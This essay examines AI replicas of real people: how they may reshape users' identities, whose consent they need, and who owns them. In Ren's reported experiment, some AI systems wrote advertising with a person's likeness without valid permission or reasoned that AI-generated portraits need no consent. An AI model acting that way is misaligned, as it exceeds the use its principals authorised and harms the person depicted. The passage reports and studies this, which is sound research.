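Self-improvement may also be a riskier motive than it sounds. *AI-Mediated Self* asks whether people who use AI to improve themselves are pursuing a future they chose or one the system made convincing. After reading hundreds of polite, well-received messages sent under her name, Maya might conclude that she had always wanted to be more tactful. If that tact is only the language model's default manner, she is drifting towards the model, as in the earlier calculation, and many other people's replicas are nudging them in the same direction.

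### Describing oneself in public

Experimental evidence suggests that people can come to believe in a role they have played, at least for a short time. In *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, Gonzales and Hancock (2008) asked 76 students to present themselves as either extroverts or introverts while answering four questions about subjects like family holidays and pastimes with friends. The students drew on real experiences that suited the role. Some typed their answers into a private document under an identification number, while others posted them on a public blog with their name, age, course, home town and dormitory.

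Afterwards the students rated what they were really like on ten scales, such as talkative to quiet. The totals ran from 10 (highly introverted) to 110 (highly extroverted).

| Where they wrote | Played an introvert | Played an extrovert |
|---|---|---|
| Public blog | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Private document | 80.6 | 71.4 |

On the blog, students' ratings of themselves matched the role they had just played. In the private document, the difference went the other way and could be due to chance. The usual explanation is *public commitment*: people feel obliged to be what they have told others they are. In an earlier experiment that Gonzales and Hancock describe, people recorded one introverted and one extroverted video of themselves and were told that others would watch only one of the two. Only the video they expected others to see changed how they saw themselves.

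The blog result is weaker for students who played extroverts. Students who played introverts rated themselves about 17 points lower if they had done so in public, but for those who played extroverts, the difference was only about 5 points and not statistically significant. The students rated themselves minutes after writing, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

It carries over best to a replica that only drafts. If Maya rewrites a draft and sends it, she has presented herself in public much as the bloggers did, but if she approves it after a glance, she has barely done so. *An Explication of Identity Shift Theory* (Carr, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Gonzales and Hancock helped to write, defines identity shift as the result of "intentional self-presentation". When a replica answers clients while Maya sleeps, she intended to run it, but she didn't intend any particular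 message to present her in any particular way, so the theory gives no reason to expect that the message alone would change her.

It could still change her indirectly. If she keeps up the gentle manner the client expects when they next meet, she is presenting herself that way publicly, deliberately and under her own name. If public commitment affects her as it affected the students, she will start to think of herself as gentle. The identity gap will close and she will no longer feel any conflict, but she will have acquired a trait that began as a tendency of a language model.

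### Watching a double

According to *social cognitive theory*, people also learn behaviour by watching others, called models, and learn more readily the more similar the model is to them. In *Virtual Self-Modeling*, Fox and Bailenson (2009) tested the most similar model available, one with the viewer's own face. They photographed students, put each student's face on a generic virtual body and showed the students the result through a virtual reality headset.

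In the first experiment, with 63 students, some saw a digital double of themselves that grew thinner as they exercised and fatter as they stood still. When the students could then stop or carry on, those with a changing double did another 16 repetitions on average. Students whose double never changed averaged fewer than 2, and those who saw an empty room averaged fewer than 1. In the second experiment, 53 students saw either their own double or a stranger gain or lose weight. Those who saw their own double did 62 repetitions on average, and those who saw a stranger did 28.

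The third experiment is the closest to a replica that acts alone, because the 73 students did nothing but watch. For a little over five minutes they saw their double running on a treadmill, their double standing around, or a stranger running. A day later they reported how they had spent the time since:

| What they watched | Average minutes of exercise in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Their double running | 142 |
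| A stranger running | 67 |
| Their double standing around | 62 |

The effect is surprisingly large for five minutes of watching, but Fox and Bailenson call the results preliminary. The students reported their own exercise, and the amounts varied enormously from one student to another. It is also unclear why watching a double would work. The Psychologist mentions one theory, that many people do not believe they can get into shape and that seeing their double do it might persuade them, but Fox and Bailenson did not measure whether the students' confidence had changed. The likeness did not need to be good, as students rated their doubles' resemblance to them at only about 2.7 out of 5.

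A replica can influence people in this way only if they watch it. Maya can learn from transcripts she reads, but not from 80 messages a day that she never opens. A chat log is also much less vivid than a running body with one's own face, and nobody has repeated the treadmill experiment with text. Most people already think they should exercise more, so the results support the self-improvement motive better than the idea that people will copy any behaviour they see in a replica.

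Some people do the opposite of what they see their replica do. Fox, Bailenson and Binney (2009) had people watch a virtual version of themselves eating. Among those who felt most present in the virtual world, men were more likely to imitate it and eat sweets, while women were more likely to hold back. Maya could similarly read her replica's soothing reply to a client, dislike it and write more bluntly from then on.

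A replica may affect the person it represents even if she never reads what it writes, because other people read it. Gonzales and Hancock trace their subject back to the sociologists Charles Cooley and George Herbert Mead, who held that people form a view of themselves partly by imagining how others see them. If colleagues who deal mostly with Maya's replica start asking her to settle their quarrels, she may infer that she is good at it. This influence doesn't require Maya to present herself intentionally or to watch her replica, so it seems the most likely of these influences to operate when a replica acts alone. It also has the least experimental evidence, since the blog posts were removed as soon as the students had finished and nobody reacted to them.

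### Talking to oneself in private

In recent studies, people have met AI versions of themselves, but nearly always in private. *AI-Mediated Self* distinguishes AI that helps people examine their own feelings and memories, an "intimate mirror", from AI that represents them to others. Of the 102 papers it reviews, 54 involve the private use and 24 the public one.

Albrecht and colleagues had 92 people each hold a conversation of about seven minutes. Three groups talked to a simulation of themselves several decades older, by text, by voice or with an animated, artificially aged face, and a control group talked to a neutral chatbot. All three groups felt more hopeful, more motivated and more connected to their future selves than the control group did. Other research has linked that sense of connection to better financial decisions and health. The three formats did not differ significantly in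 their effects, so participants apparently did not need to see or hear themselves. Those who found the conversation more persuasive tended to benefit more. Because the control chatbot was neutral, the study can't show how much of the benefit came from talking to *oneself*. An invented older adviser with the same information about the participant might have done as well.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues showed that a future self can also steer people. Their 192 participants, aged 18 to 28, each named a decision they had not yet made, such as whether to go to law school or medical school. Some talked to one older self who had taken one of the two paths, and they moved towards that path more often than a control group that only imagined the future. Participants who met an older self for each path moved in both directions. Another group also met a self who had taken a third path, which the system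 invented from their goals and values, and more of them adopted that path than in the control group.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues present the third path as a way to expand people's choices, and it could do that for somebody stuck between two bad options. But the simulation was not based on any information about how these lives would turn out, and its persuasiveness was one of the two best predictors of whether people changed their minds. The other was their sense of control over their own lives, and people who felt more in control were more likely to change. Whoever decides which future selves a person meets therefore has some power over what that person chooses. The study recorded which way participants were leaning after the conversation, so it does not show whether anyone enrolled in a different school.

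Therapists have long asked people to talk to themselves, for example by writing themselves letters or addressing an imagined part of themselves in an empty chair. Shirvani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health professionals and six prospective users about chatbots that would make this a real conversation by copying how the user talks. The appeal is that people can look at their thoughts from outside. But a faithful copy of someone who is harsh on themselves will be harsh on them too, and may confirm the beliefs that are making them unhappy. Shirvani and colleagues therefore treat the chatbot's likeness to the user as something designers can adjust, and suggest that some users may be better off with a variant of themselves than an exact copy. They also limit their proposals to people with mild difficulties. The interviews collected expert opinion and did not measure the results of treatment.

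*AI-Mediated Self* reports other ways private reflection can go wrong. In one study, people who considered simulated versions of themselves who had taken different paths feared that they would "regret more". In another, a chatbot that encouraged people to reflect on their health made them overconfident in their ability to diagnose themselves.

These studies provide little evidence about replicas that deal with other people. Someone who talks to a simulated self takes part in every exchange, knows it is a simulation and can end the conversation. No audience will expect them to live up to what it said. The benefits come from thinking about one's own life, which people don't have to do when a replica answers clients for them. The harms don't transfer directly either. The review's studies of representation are more relevant, although they are not about full replicas. American teenagers who used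 language models for their college application essays produced accounts that were less personally meaningful than the ones they wrote alone. They also thought the AI's essays were better, which made some of them less confident in their own abilities. Maya might similarly lose confidence if clients began to praise her replica's emails.

A person can use the same replica to reflect on themselves and to speak for them to others. Someone who has found it helpful for reflection may be more willing to let it speak for them, even though liking its company would not show them whether they want other people to know them through it.

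### One self or many

Lee and colleagues' idea of fragmentation assumes that people have a cohesive view of themselves, which there are reasons to doubt. *AI-Mediated Self* describes Sherry Turkle's research on early online communities, which found people trying out different identities in different places and challenged the assumption that the self is unified and stable. The communication theory of identity also allows for many roles. Ruth might be strict with suppliers, silly with her sister and patient with her piano pupils without anyone thinking her identity was fragmented. On this view, using one replica for suppliers and another for pupils would just continue what she already does.

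But Ruth remembers what she has said in each role, and she can give up a role that no longer suits her. A replica can keep playing a role after she has given it up, and say new things in it without her knowledge. Having many selves is therefore harmless in itself, but a version of her becomes troubling when she no longer recognises it or can't change it. Two replicas that Ruth reviews and updates might disturb her less than one that an old employer keeps running.

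Liu and colleagues raise nearly the opposite concern, that a replica could reduce a person's many-sided identity to one dimension, because the replica mostly captures the enacted layer. If Ruth's replica uses the same pleasant tone with her suppliers, sister and pupils, and she adopts that tone to be consistent, her identity will have fewer sides than before. *AI-Mediated Self* reports a related fear among autistic people that AI tools would reinforce *masking*, the tiring habit of hiding autistic traits to fit in.

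For someone with a single replica, flattening seems the more likely danger, because language models tend strongly towards one agreeable manner. It is also harder to notice, since a person whose replica makes her a little more uniform may be complimented for it, whereas two replicas that contradict each other will eventually embarrass the person they represent.

### What a longitudinal study would have to measure

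Gonzales and Hancock suggested following bloggers over time to find out whether brief changes in how people see themselves become permanent. A study of replicas would have to follow participants for months, starting before they had a replica. Researchers would first need to record how each person saw themselves, how they wanted particular audiences to see them, and how they wrote without help. They should compare all later results with these early records, since the person and the replica may change together.

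People who want a replica may already differ from those who don't, so comparing users with non-users would not be enough to show that replicas change people. Researchers could instead randomly assign volunteers to a replica that answers other people for them, a replica they only talk to in private, or an ordinary assistant. With the volunteers' consent, they could also make some of the replicas that answer other people slightly warmer than the volunteers themselves and others slightly blunter. If volunteers with warmer replicas became warmer and those with blunter replicas became blunter, the replicas would probably be the cause.

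The study would also have to distinguish between the ways the replica could have changed Maya's behavior. If she became gentler only with clients who had met the replica, she would probably be trying to appear consistent. If she also became gentler with old friends who had never dealt with it, her view of herself might have changed. Records of how many transcripts she read would help show whether she had learned by following its example, and interviews with her contacts would show whether they had begun to treat her differently.

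Identity gaps need to be measured separately from changes in behaviour, because someone can behave differently without minding it. Researchers could mix messages that Maya wrote before and during the study and ask her how well each one expresses who she is. *AI-Mediated Self* lists existing questionnaires on authenticity and on how well something fits a person's view of themselves. It also adapts a scale that psychologists use for close relationships, in which overlapping circles show how far another person has become part of the self. In the adapted version, the second circle stands for an AI. A growing overlap would not be bad in itself, but if the identity gap also widened, it would suggest that Maya felt bound to something she did not recognise as herself.

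At the end, the researchers should switch the replicas off and keep measuring to see whether the changes last. They should also follow up the people who dropped out, since the people a replica disturbed most would be the first to stop using it. Asking the remaining participants whether they are happy with how they have changed would not settle whether the change was good, because the replica may have altered what they value. Suppose Maya is glad after a year to have become more tactful. Her answer is better evidence that the change was good if, before the replica sent its first message, she had listed tact among the things she wanted.

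## Whose consent a replica needs

Volunteers for a study like that would agree to a replica before it was built, but the replica would also use information from people who hadn't agreed to anything. Maya's clients wrote many of the emails her replica learns from, and whoever writes to it next month may mention an illness or a pay dispute that it then stores. The original, the correspondents whose messages are in the archive and the interactors whose conversations the replica may keep all have something to consent to.

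### Danaher and Nyholm's principle

Danaher and Nyholm propose a principle that they hope people with very different moral views can accept. On their view, making and using a replica is permissible if five conditions hold:

1. The original gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It does at least some good.
3. People who deal with it know that it is a replica.
4. Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
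5. Nobody can rightly expect the real person to be there instead.

A replica that meets all five conditions is acceptable, but that doesn't make it a good idea. Danaher and Nyholm don't claim that each condition is necessary, so a replica that fails one may still be acceptable. For example, a historian might be justified in building a replica of a politician who died recently and never consented.

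Some of the conditions are easy to meet. Someone who talks to their own replica at night because it amuses them meets the second, which requires a value that other people could recognise. A fraudster's income from stolen identities doesn't count. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2024), Danaher sums up their view that the risks are significant and hard to mitigate.

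The replica of Daniel Dennett passes because Dennett agreed to it and to the specific uses its makers proposed, the makers were open about what they were doing, and the experiment had some scientific value. But he also wanted to outlaw "counterfeit people", his name for all artificial beings that resemble persons, and called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". His consent covered one research project, and it would be a mistake to read it as approval of the technology.

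### What the original has to know

Danaher and Nyholm argue that consent to a replica requires much more than ticking a box to accept software terms. The person being copied must know who is copying them and for what purpose. They should be able to try the replica before anyone else does, and to veto it at that point. If the builder later plans to change the replica or put it to a new use, the person has to consent again, and they can withdraw consent at any time.

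Two well-known psychologists had none of these opportunities. Politico's *Rise of the AI psychbots* presented their replicas as evidence of a "policy vacuum around digital consent". Martin Seligman learned of his from an email. Yukun Zhao, a former graduate student of his, had spent two months with a team in Beijing and Wuhan feeding Seligman's writings into AI software to make a chatbot called "Ask Martin". According to a passage of Politico's report quoted in the forum post *AI Psychologist Chatbot*, the entrepreneur Alex Furmansky built a replica of the psychotherapist Esther Perel from her podcasts and used it to get over a heartbreak. She found out when a friend forwarded her his blog post about it.

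Both psychologists later accepted their replicas, according to Best of AI's *A New Kind of AI Copy Can Fully Replicate Famous People* (2024), a summary of the same report. Seligman shared his with friends and family. Their acceptance gives the builders permission from then on, but it doesn't show that the builders were right to go ahead without asking, because they couldn't have known what the answer would be. A finished replica is also harder to refuse than a proposal, particularly when refusing means asking a former student to throw away two months of work.

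The writing tool Grammarly had a feature, "Expert Review", that gave paying users AI feedback "inspired" by named writers and academics, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that none of them appear to have given permission. The journalist Julia Angwin, one of those named, sued on 11 March 2026, and Grammarly withdrew the feature. In a piece quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Angwin wrote that she had learned from an online article that a company was selling "a deepfake of my mind".

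Grammarly's "Expert Review" feature may have copied little of Angwin beyond her name. She said the edits under her name made sentences "worse, more complex", as quoted in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026), and a generic model with her name attached could have produced them. That hardly weakens her complaint, because it was her name that gave users a reason to trust the advice.

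Grammarly's parent company defended the feature by pointing out that the experts' works are publicly available, according to thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). Dennett's books, Seligman's writings and Perel's podcasts are also publicly available. But letting people read and argue with a book is different from letting them produce new advice under the writer's name. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also doubt that public data settles the matter. A model trained on it may find patterns that no reader would, and can then apply them to situations the writer never discussed.

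### Weighing consent against other values

A group of 23 researchers has since proposed a more flexible approach in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people should judge replicas as tools for particular contexts, not as one general technology. Their two-tier framework rests on harm and proportionality, supported by four values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value matters can vary between, say, medicine and entertainment. The group includes Nyholm and Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the makers of the Dennett replica. According to an earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), the framework came out of an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025.

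The two approaches differ most when consent is missing. Suppose a hospital wants to build a replica of an unconscious patient to help predict which treatment he would choose. He never agreed to one, so Danaher and Nyholm's first condition is not met, and their principle does not settle whether the replica is permissible. Under the two-tier framework, the doctors could weigh the missing permission against the harm of guessing his wishes without a replica. A television company that wanted the same replica for a comedy show would have much less to weigh against the missing permission.

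This flexibility is useful when nobody can ask the original, but riskier when the original has refused, because an operator who expects large benefits can always argue that they outweigh the refusal. Angwin would presumably want her consent to be required. Hurshman and colleagues' term "information permission" has the advantage that it could naturally extend to correspondents, whose information is in the replica although nobody is imitating them.

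### Whether agreeing once is enough

The original's informed consent may not remove other people's grounds to object. One difficulty is that nobody can list in advance what a replica will say, since its purpose is to produce new answers. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, cites an argument by Pistilli and Trevelin that consent given at one moment can't cover open-ended future outputs.

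Patients, however, consent to operations without knowing how they will turn out, and Maya could accept a range of risks in the same way. But a surgeon can usually say how often each complication occurs, and Maya learns much less from a trial of her replica. A replica that goes wrong in 3% of conversations would still get through a trial of 100 without a mistake about one time in 20 (0.97^100 is roughly 0.05). At Lennybot's rate of about 100 conversations a day, it would then have about three bad ones a day. To rule out an error rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, she would need about 3,000 conversations without a mistake, and they would have to resemble the ones other people will have. So her consent is better seen as permission to start, which she may have good reason to narrow once she sees how the replica behaves.

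Consent also has to be free. Danaher notes on Philosophical Disquisitions that employers are already proposing to copy their employees. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine the owner of an online tutoring service where all the parents want the same tutor. At first the owner uses a replica of the tutor only when the tutor is ill. If the parents are just as satisfied with the replica, the owner may wonder whether to keep employing the tutor, and whether the replica could replace the other tutors too.

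The first request sounds harmless, and a tutor who needs the job will find it hard to refuse. Danaher and Nyholm's condition would make the owner ask again before replacing the tutor, but by then the owner would already have a working replica, leaving the tutor with less bargaining power. The other tutors have no say, although they may lose their jobs because their colleague consented. An employer could make the choice freer by agreeing at the start to pay for each use and to stop using the replica when the employment ends, but these terms would protect only the tutor who was copied.

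The right to withdraw can also give a person less control than it seems to. If Maya changes her mind after a year, the operator can switch off the service in a minute and delete her messages from any store that the replica searches. Fine-tuning is harder to undo, and the surest remedy is to discard the model. None of these steps deletes copies that other people have made or takes back what the replica has told people. Danaher and Nyholm compare the problem of copies with music, which became almost impossible to protect from piracy once people could share it as digital files. They point out that a biological double would be easier to control, since one could at least lock it up.

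The operator may not cooperate either, as Caryn Marjorie found with Forever Voices. A right to withdraw is most useful if the parties prepare for it before release. For example, they could agree to keep the model only on one company's servers and put in writing what that company must delete and by when.

### Continuing control

These problems all arise after the original has consented. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *Beloved Afterlives* that treating consent as a single event "freezes authority at the moment of creation", while the replica may later run on a new model, change owners or reach audiences nobody anticipated. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, published by Tech Policy Press, similarly argues that Danaher and Nyholm's principle must come with lasting control over the underlying data.

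Ren turns this idea into five controls for the licensed use of a person's likeness. The right-hand column applies them to Maya's replica.

| Control | What it requires | For Maya's replica |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A check of every use against what the person permitted | It may arrange meetings but not discuss fees |
| Provenance | A traceable record of where the output came from | A log shows which version wrote each message |
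| Attribution | Telling recipients about the AI origin and any relevant rights | Each message carries a label |
| Settlement | A record of use that matches the agreed terms | Her employer pays her for each client it advises |
| Revocation | A way to narrow or withdraw permission, with a defined effect | It stops answering on the day she says so |

Ren tested parts of this scheme on five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in 1,014 runs that all used Ren's own face. In a typical run, the system received a portrait, a request from a fictional marketing team to use it, a record of what Ren had permitted, and a rule that any use of a real person's likeness needs valid permission for that purpose. In the main set of runs, the systems allowed all 60 requests that Ren had permitted and none of the 300 others. In those 300 cases, Ren had refused, withdrawn permission or permitted only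 something else, or there was no record, sometimes with a claim that Ren had agreed verbally.

The systems did worse without the rule. When simply asked to write the material for an advertisement, they wrote it in 12 of 75 runs where they had no valid permission. Nine of those 12 runs were ChatGPT's, and each time it added a warning about the licence to the finished work. None of the systems wrote the material when Ren had refused or withdrawn permission.

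When the rule was in place but no permission was on record, the systems at first allowed none of 29 requests. They allowed 5 of 30 when Ren added a note describing the origin of the image, and 8 of 30 when the note also named the marketing team as the owner of the image file. All 13 mistakes involved a portrait that an AI had generated from Ren's photograph. The systems' stated reason was that an AI-generated image doesn't show a real person, so nobody's permission was necessary. The same mistake would be much more serious with digital replicas, because everything a replica produces is AI-generated.

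The experiment was narrow, and Ren acknowledges most of its limits. It used one person's face and three runs for each combination of conditions, and it didn't test attribution or settlement. It also concerned images, and it is much easier to judge whether a skincare advertisement falls within a licence for a conference programme than whether "Yes, the 14th works for me" falls within what Maya allowed. The revocation result shows that a system refuses new requests when it can detect that permission has ended, but not that anyone can stop a copy that never checks the record.

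Ren also declares a commercial project with the technology company Volcengine on the authorised use of artists' likenesses, which gives Ren a reason to prefer a scheme in which people license their likenesses for payment. This matters little for the counts in the main experiment, which followed mechanical scoring rules, but it matters more for the choice of controls. The "settlement" control assumes that the person being replicated wants to sell, and many people would rather not have a replica at any price.

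Current services tell the public little about these controls. Shi and DiFranzo read the public pages of 93 services and found little information about consent or authority in 82, about ways to object in 82, and about deleting or exporting data in 77. Most of the services commemorate the dead, and only 17 are persona or companion platforms. Some may have controls that they don't advertise, but a person who discovers that a stranger has made a replica of them has no account with the service and can see only its public pages.

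### The people who wrote the other messages

A replica can involve many other people's words. In Wellyanto and colleagues' archive, other people wrote about 265,000 of the messages. A builder can't easily leave these out, because a reply such as "Yes, but only if he apologises first" makes little sense without the message it answers.

Correspondents may have a stronger claim over what a replica stores than over what the original remembers, though one could argue that the claims are the same. Suppose Ruth's sister once wrote to her about a miscarriage, and the message has affected how Ruth talks to her ever since. Nobody thinks Ruth needed permission to remember it. But Ruth also knows not to mention it to their cousin, and her replica may have the message without that judgement. The company running the replica now has the message too, although the sister entrusted it only to Ruth.

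Asking every correspondent for consent would be fairest to them, but it would let anyone who had written to Ruth in ten years stop her. Shi and DiFranzo suggest a compromise in which affected people would have standing to ask for notice, review, correction or the removal of particular material, but would not each have an equal veto. They developed the idea partly by studying services that turn dead pets into chatbots or memorials. A pet can't consent, so the remaining question is whose photographs and memories the service is using, and several people may have looked after the same pet.

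The compromise for Ruth's replica could depend on what the replica does with the messages. If the builder uses her sister's words only to learn how Ruth replies, and the replica can't repeat them, it may be enough to tell her sister and remove anything she objects to. If the replica can quote the messages or pass on facts from them, it should need her sister's agreement. Redacting the archive, as Wellyanto and colleagues did, reduces the risk, but close relatives can often recognise one another from the story alone.

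People can also make replicas of those they correspond with. Anyone who has exchanged messages with a partner for years has most of what they need to make a replica of that partner after a break-up. DigitalToday reports that people have used chatbots to copy former lovers. The philosopher Paula Sweeney calls such replicas "ex-bots", and Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, places them in an ethical grey area. The messages are lawfully on the builder's phone, and the former partner may never find out about the replica.

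*"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (Young, 2026) explains what is wrong with this even if no information leaks. Watching people reveals facts about them, and profiling allows guesses. A simulation also gives what Young calls *relational access*, because somebody can question, befriend or insult an interactive stand-in while the real person is absent and has no say. Young therefore proposes a presumptive right not to be simulated, separate from any right over the data. In his main example, from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the engineer Geordi La Forge has good reason to consult the technical records of a designer, Leah Brahms. He then has the ship's computer turn them into a Brahms he can talk to, and becomes attracted to her. The real Brahms is furious when she visits and discovers the program.

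Young's right is not absolute, and it is most open to dispute when a replica is used privately. Danaher and Nyholm consider someone who throws darts at a picture of their boss on a bedroom door, which is surely allowed. They argue that a private replica of the boss is different because it requires far more personal data and is unlikely to stay private. Neither point is decisive against a former partner who already has the messages and tells nobody. Relational access is a better answer, because a replica supplies an ex's side of an argument from what the ex once wrote in confidence, whereas someone who only imagines the argument has to supply both sides.

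### The people who talk to it

Interactors are the easiest group to ask, since they are present when the conversation starts. Danaher and Nyholm's transparency condition requires that they know they are talking to a replica. This matters most when they are likely to act on what they hear, such as a diagnosis from what seems to be their own doctor. But they can know it is a replica and still not know who can read the conversation afterwards.

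Circle's employees, for example, find Allaire's replica useful for trying out ideas because they face no consequences for a bad one. If Allaire could read the logs, he would see the bad ideas anyway. Marjorie did read logs of her fans' conversations, including those of fans who believed they were confiding in software that imitated her.

A replica with stored memory can reveal to one client what another has told it. If the builder later trains the replica on these conversations, the people who talk to it also become sources of its training data. They should therefore know at the start whether the operator keeps the conversation, who can read it and whether the replica will learn from it. Even then, their consent is less free if they have no good alternative to using the replica, as when a manager answers employees' questions only through one.

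### Practising on a replica

People who interact with a replica can also use it against the person it copies, even when everyone knows it is a replica. The job candidate imagined by McIlroy-Young and colleagues can extract private facts from the interviewer's replica and also test styles on it, being boastful in one attempt and modest in the next. A journalist could do the same before an interview, or a fundraiser before a pitch.

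How much this matters depends on the encounter. Chess players have always studied their opponents' past games, and a replica of the opponent mostly saves them effort. But one player's gain is the other's loss, so the game becomes unfair if only one of them has a replica. A job interview can benefit both sides. If the candidate learns that the interviewer cares about teamwork and mentions a relevant project, the interviewer learns something true and useful. But the interviewer gains nothing if the candidate learns only that a story about dogs makes up for a weak answer.

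Practising for a date on a replica of the other person is harder to defend. Asking a friend of one's date for advice is normal, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare practising on a replica to the film *Groundhog Day*, whose hero can repeat the same day until he gets it right. People on a first date are trying to find out how they get on, and that is harder if one of them has already rehearsed the evening many times. The tactic also works better because the other person doesn't know about it, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues take as a sign that consent is missing.

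The advantage is limited with present replicas because even one with plenty of personal data can be a poor likeness, as the Columbia study showed. Someone who practises on one may mostly be learning what a language model responds well to. They could arrive overconfident, as La Forge did when he met the real Brahms expecting her to be like the replica he had talked to. But even a poor likeness can reveal private facts, such as the interviewer's divorce, if they are in its data.

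The original's consent doesn't prevent any of this, as one family's experience in 2026 shows. Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist, made a replica of herself for her 15-year-old son to consult during her frequent work trips (Landymore, 2026, *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, recounting a Business Insider article). She uploaded documents about her values and the family rules, along with screenshots of her texts with her son, so his messages went into the replica too. He asked it for advice, as she had hoped, but he also asked how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago. It began by telling him that his mother "very much values new experiences".

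Baldeo first felt she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning", then decided it was a clever use of something she hadn't built for that purpose. She had built and operated the replica of herself, and she knew its only user better than almost anyone, but she still didn't foresee this use, which might be one of the first a teenager would think of.

Whether he manipulated her depends on what he learned. One test is whether the approach would still have worked if she had known about it. An appeal to new experiences probably would, because it gives her a reason she accepts. If he had instead learned from the replica that she gives in to anything after a long flight, his success would have depended on her not noticing. The coffee shop seems to be an appeal to new experiences, and the advice was so general that he could have thought of it himself.

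An operator could discourage the second kind by having the replica refuse questions about how to influence its original, and by watching for people who keep rephrasing the same question. Watching for repeated questions requires a record of what interactors say, which they may have wanted to keep private. Counting the attempts without storing the text would protect both sides better than keeping a full transcript. In Baldeo's family, a full transcript would show Baldeo every attempt to learn how to influence her, and also anything her son had asked the replica because he didn't want to ask her.

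## Who owns and controls a replica

Owning a replica covers several kinds of control, and different people can hold them. Sarah Baldeo built and ran the replica that coached her son, so she could rewrite its instructions or shut it down. Daniel, the engineer whose old employer keeps a replica of him to advise customers, can do neither.

### The parts of ownership

When somebody builds a replica with a commercial AI service, control usually divides like this:

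| Part | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|
| Source messages | Each writer has the copyright in their own messages, while the builder and the provider have copies |
| Prompt or trained model | The builder has the prompt, and the provider has the model |
| Stored memory | The operator, on the provider's servers |
| Outputs | The provider's customer |
| Name and likeness | The original |
| Income | Whoever charges for access, unless a contract shares it |
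| Power to switch it off | The operator and the provider, each separately |

Someone who receives a letter owns the paper but not the right to publish the words. J.D. Salinger used this rule in 1987 to stop a biographer from quoting his unpublished letters, which the recipients had given to university libraries. Under the same rule, the lead author's correspondents held the right to publish most of the messages in Wellyanto and colleagues' archive. In the United States and Britain, however, employers normally hold the copyright in emails that employees write as part of their job.

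Providers' terms of service deal mostly with inputs and outputs. Under OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, users keep their "ownership rights in Input" and "own the Output". They must also have every permission needed for what they upload, so the person building a replica is responsible for having permission to use other people's messages. OpenAI gives users its own rights in the output, "if any", and Anthropic's consumer terms contain the same qualification. This qualification matters because the US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. If Maya's replica composes a clever reply by itself, she may own the reply under her contract but have no copyright to stop others from copying it.

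These terms don't give Maya the model. She can take a prompt to a competitor, and the stored memories too if the provider lets her export them. But a fine-tuned version of a closed model runs only on the provider's computers, so if she leaves, she has to train a new one. OpenAI promises in its terms to give advance notice and refund anything prepaid if it discontinues a service, but neither makes up for losing a replica her clients rely on.

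The person a replica is based on may not be able to switch it off. Caryn Marjorie couldn't stop Forever Voices from running hers, although it used her name and face.

### Property or personal rights

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that ownership is "the wrong frame" for replicas. They think neither the original nor the provider should own one outright, and that the original should have rights over it no matter who runs it. Maya should be able to inspect what the replica has learned, correct its mistakes, narrow its authority, suspend it, delete or export her data, and retire an outdated model. Bonagiri and colleagues would also limit other people's access, so that an employer or insurer couldn't use a replica's output just because the replica exists.

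In Tech Policy Press, the legal scholar Mark Fenwick and the lawyer Paul Jurcys take nearly the opposite view. They argue that you own a replica that a corporation makes of you, because it is "an extension of you". Their principle of *data dominion* would let people exclude others from the data behind a replica, authorise particular uses and benefit from the value it generates. Jurcys co-founded a personal-data company, which might gain from such a system.

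The claim that a replica is an extension of the person it copies is a poor basis for giving that person property rights in it. A replica that answers clients while the person is elsewhere is hardly part of them. If it were, that would be a reason to forbid its sale, as most countries forbid the sale of kidneys.

The practical case for treating a replica as property is better. Owners can license property, so Maya could charge a design school to use her replica for one course. The fee would also give a court a starting point for working out what an unauthorised user owes her. Most importantly, property rights apply even to people who have no agreement with the owner. If Maya's only protection is her contract with a provider, she can't enforce it against another company that obtains a copy of the model.

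Control also affects how much work people are willing to put into a replica. Zhang and Xu analyse this problem for AI agents that operate a user's online accounts, where a platform can block the agent after the user has done the work of setting it up. Their reasoning also applies to replicas. Suppose Maya could correct her replica with $3,000 worth of her time, which would make it worth $5,000 more to her. But the replica runs only on one provider's servers, and the provider can raise its fee afterwards. If they split the $5,000 equally, she gains $2,500 for $3,000 worth of work. Maya expects this, so she leaves the mistakes in. If she could move the replica to another provider, the first one couldn't raise its fee as much.

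Zhang and Xu don't conclude that users should have complete control, because a user and the maker of her agent don't bear all the risks they create for other people. The same objection applies to giving Maya sole ownership of her replica, because it also contains her clients' messages.

Most of the practical advantages of ownership don't require full property rights. European data-protection rights apply to any organisation that decides how to use personal data, whether or not it has a contract with the person. China's Civil Code protects names, portraits and voices through personality rights. People can't transfer or give up these rights, but they can license their names and portraits for money.

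Full ownership adds the power to sell the right permanently, which is the power the person replicated has most reason to fear. Daniel might have signed away the rights to any future replica on his first day at work, years before anyone built one. A right to correct the replica would still be useful to him now if the law had never allowed him to sell that right.

Laws differ on how much control people can sign away. Tennessee lets people freely assign their rights in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The U.S. Senate bill *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would also create a property right, but in the version its sponsors introduced in May, people could not assign it during their lifetime. They could only license it, and each licence could last at most ten years and would need a signed document that describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A licence for someone under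 18 could last at most five years, would end when they turned 18 and would need a court's approval. Licences under collective bargaining agreements would be exempt from these licensing rules. Under Chinese law, a person who has licensed their portrait for a fixed period can cancel early for a good reason, though they may have to compensate the other side.

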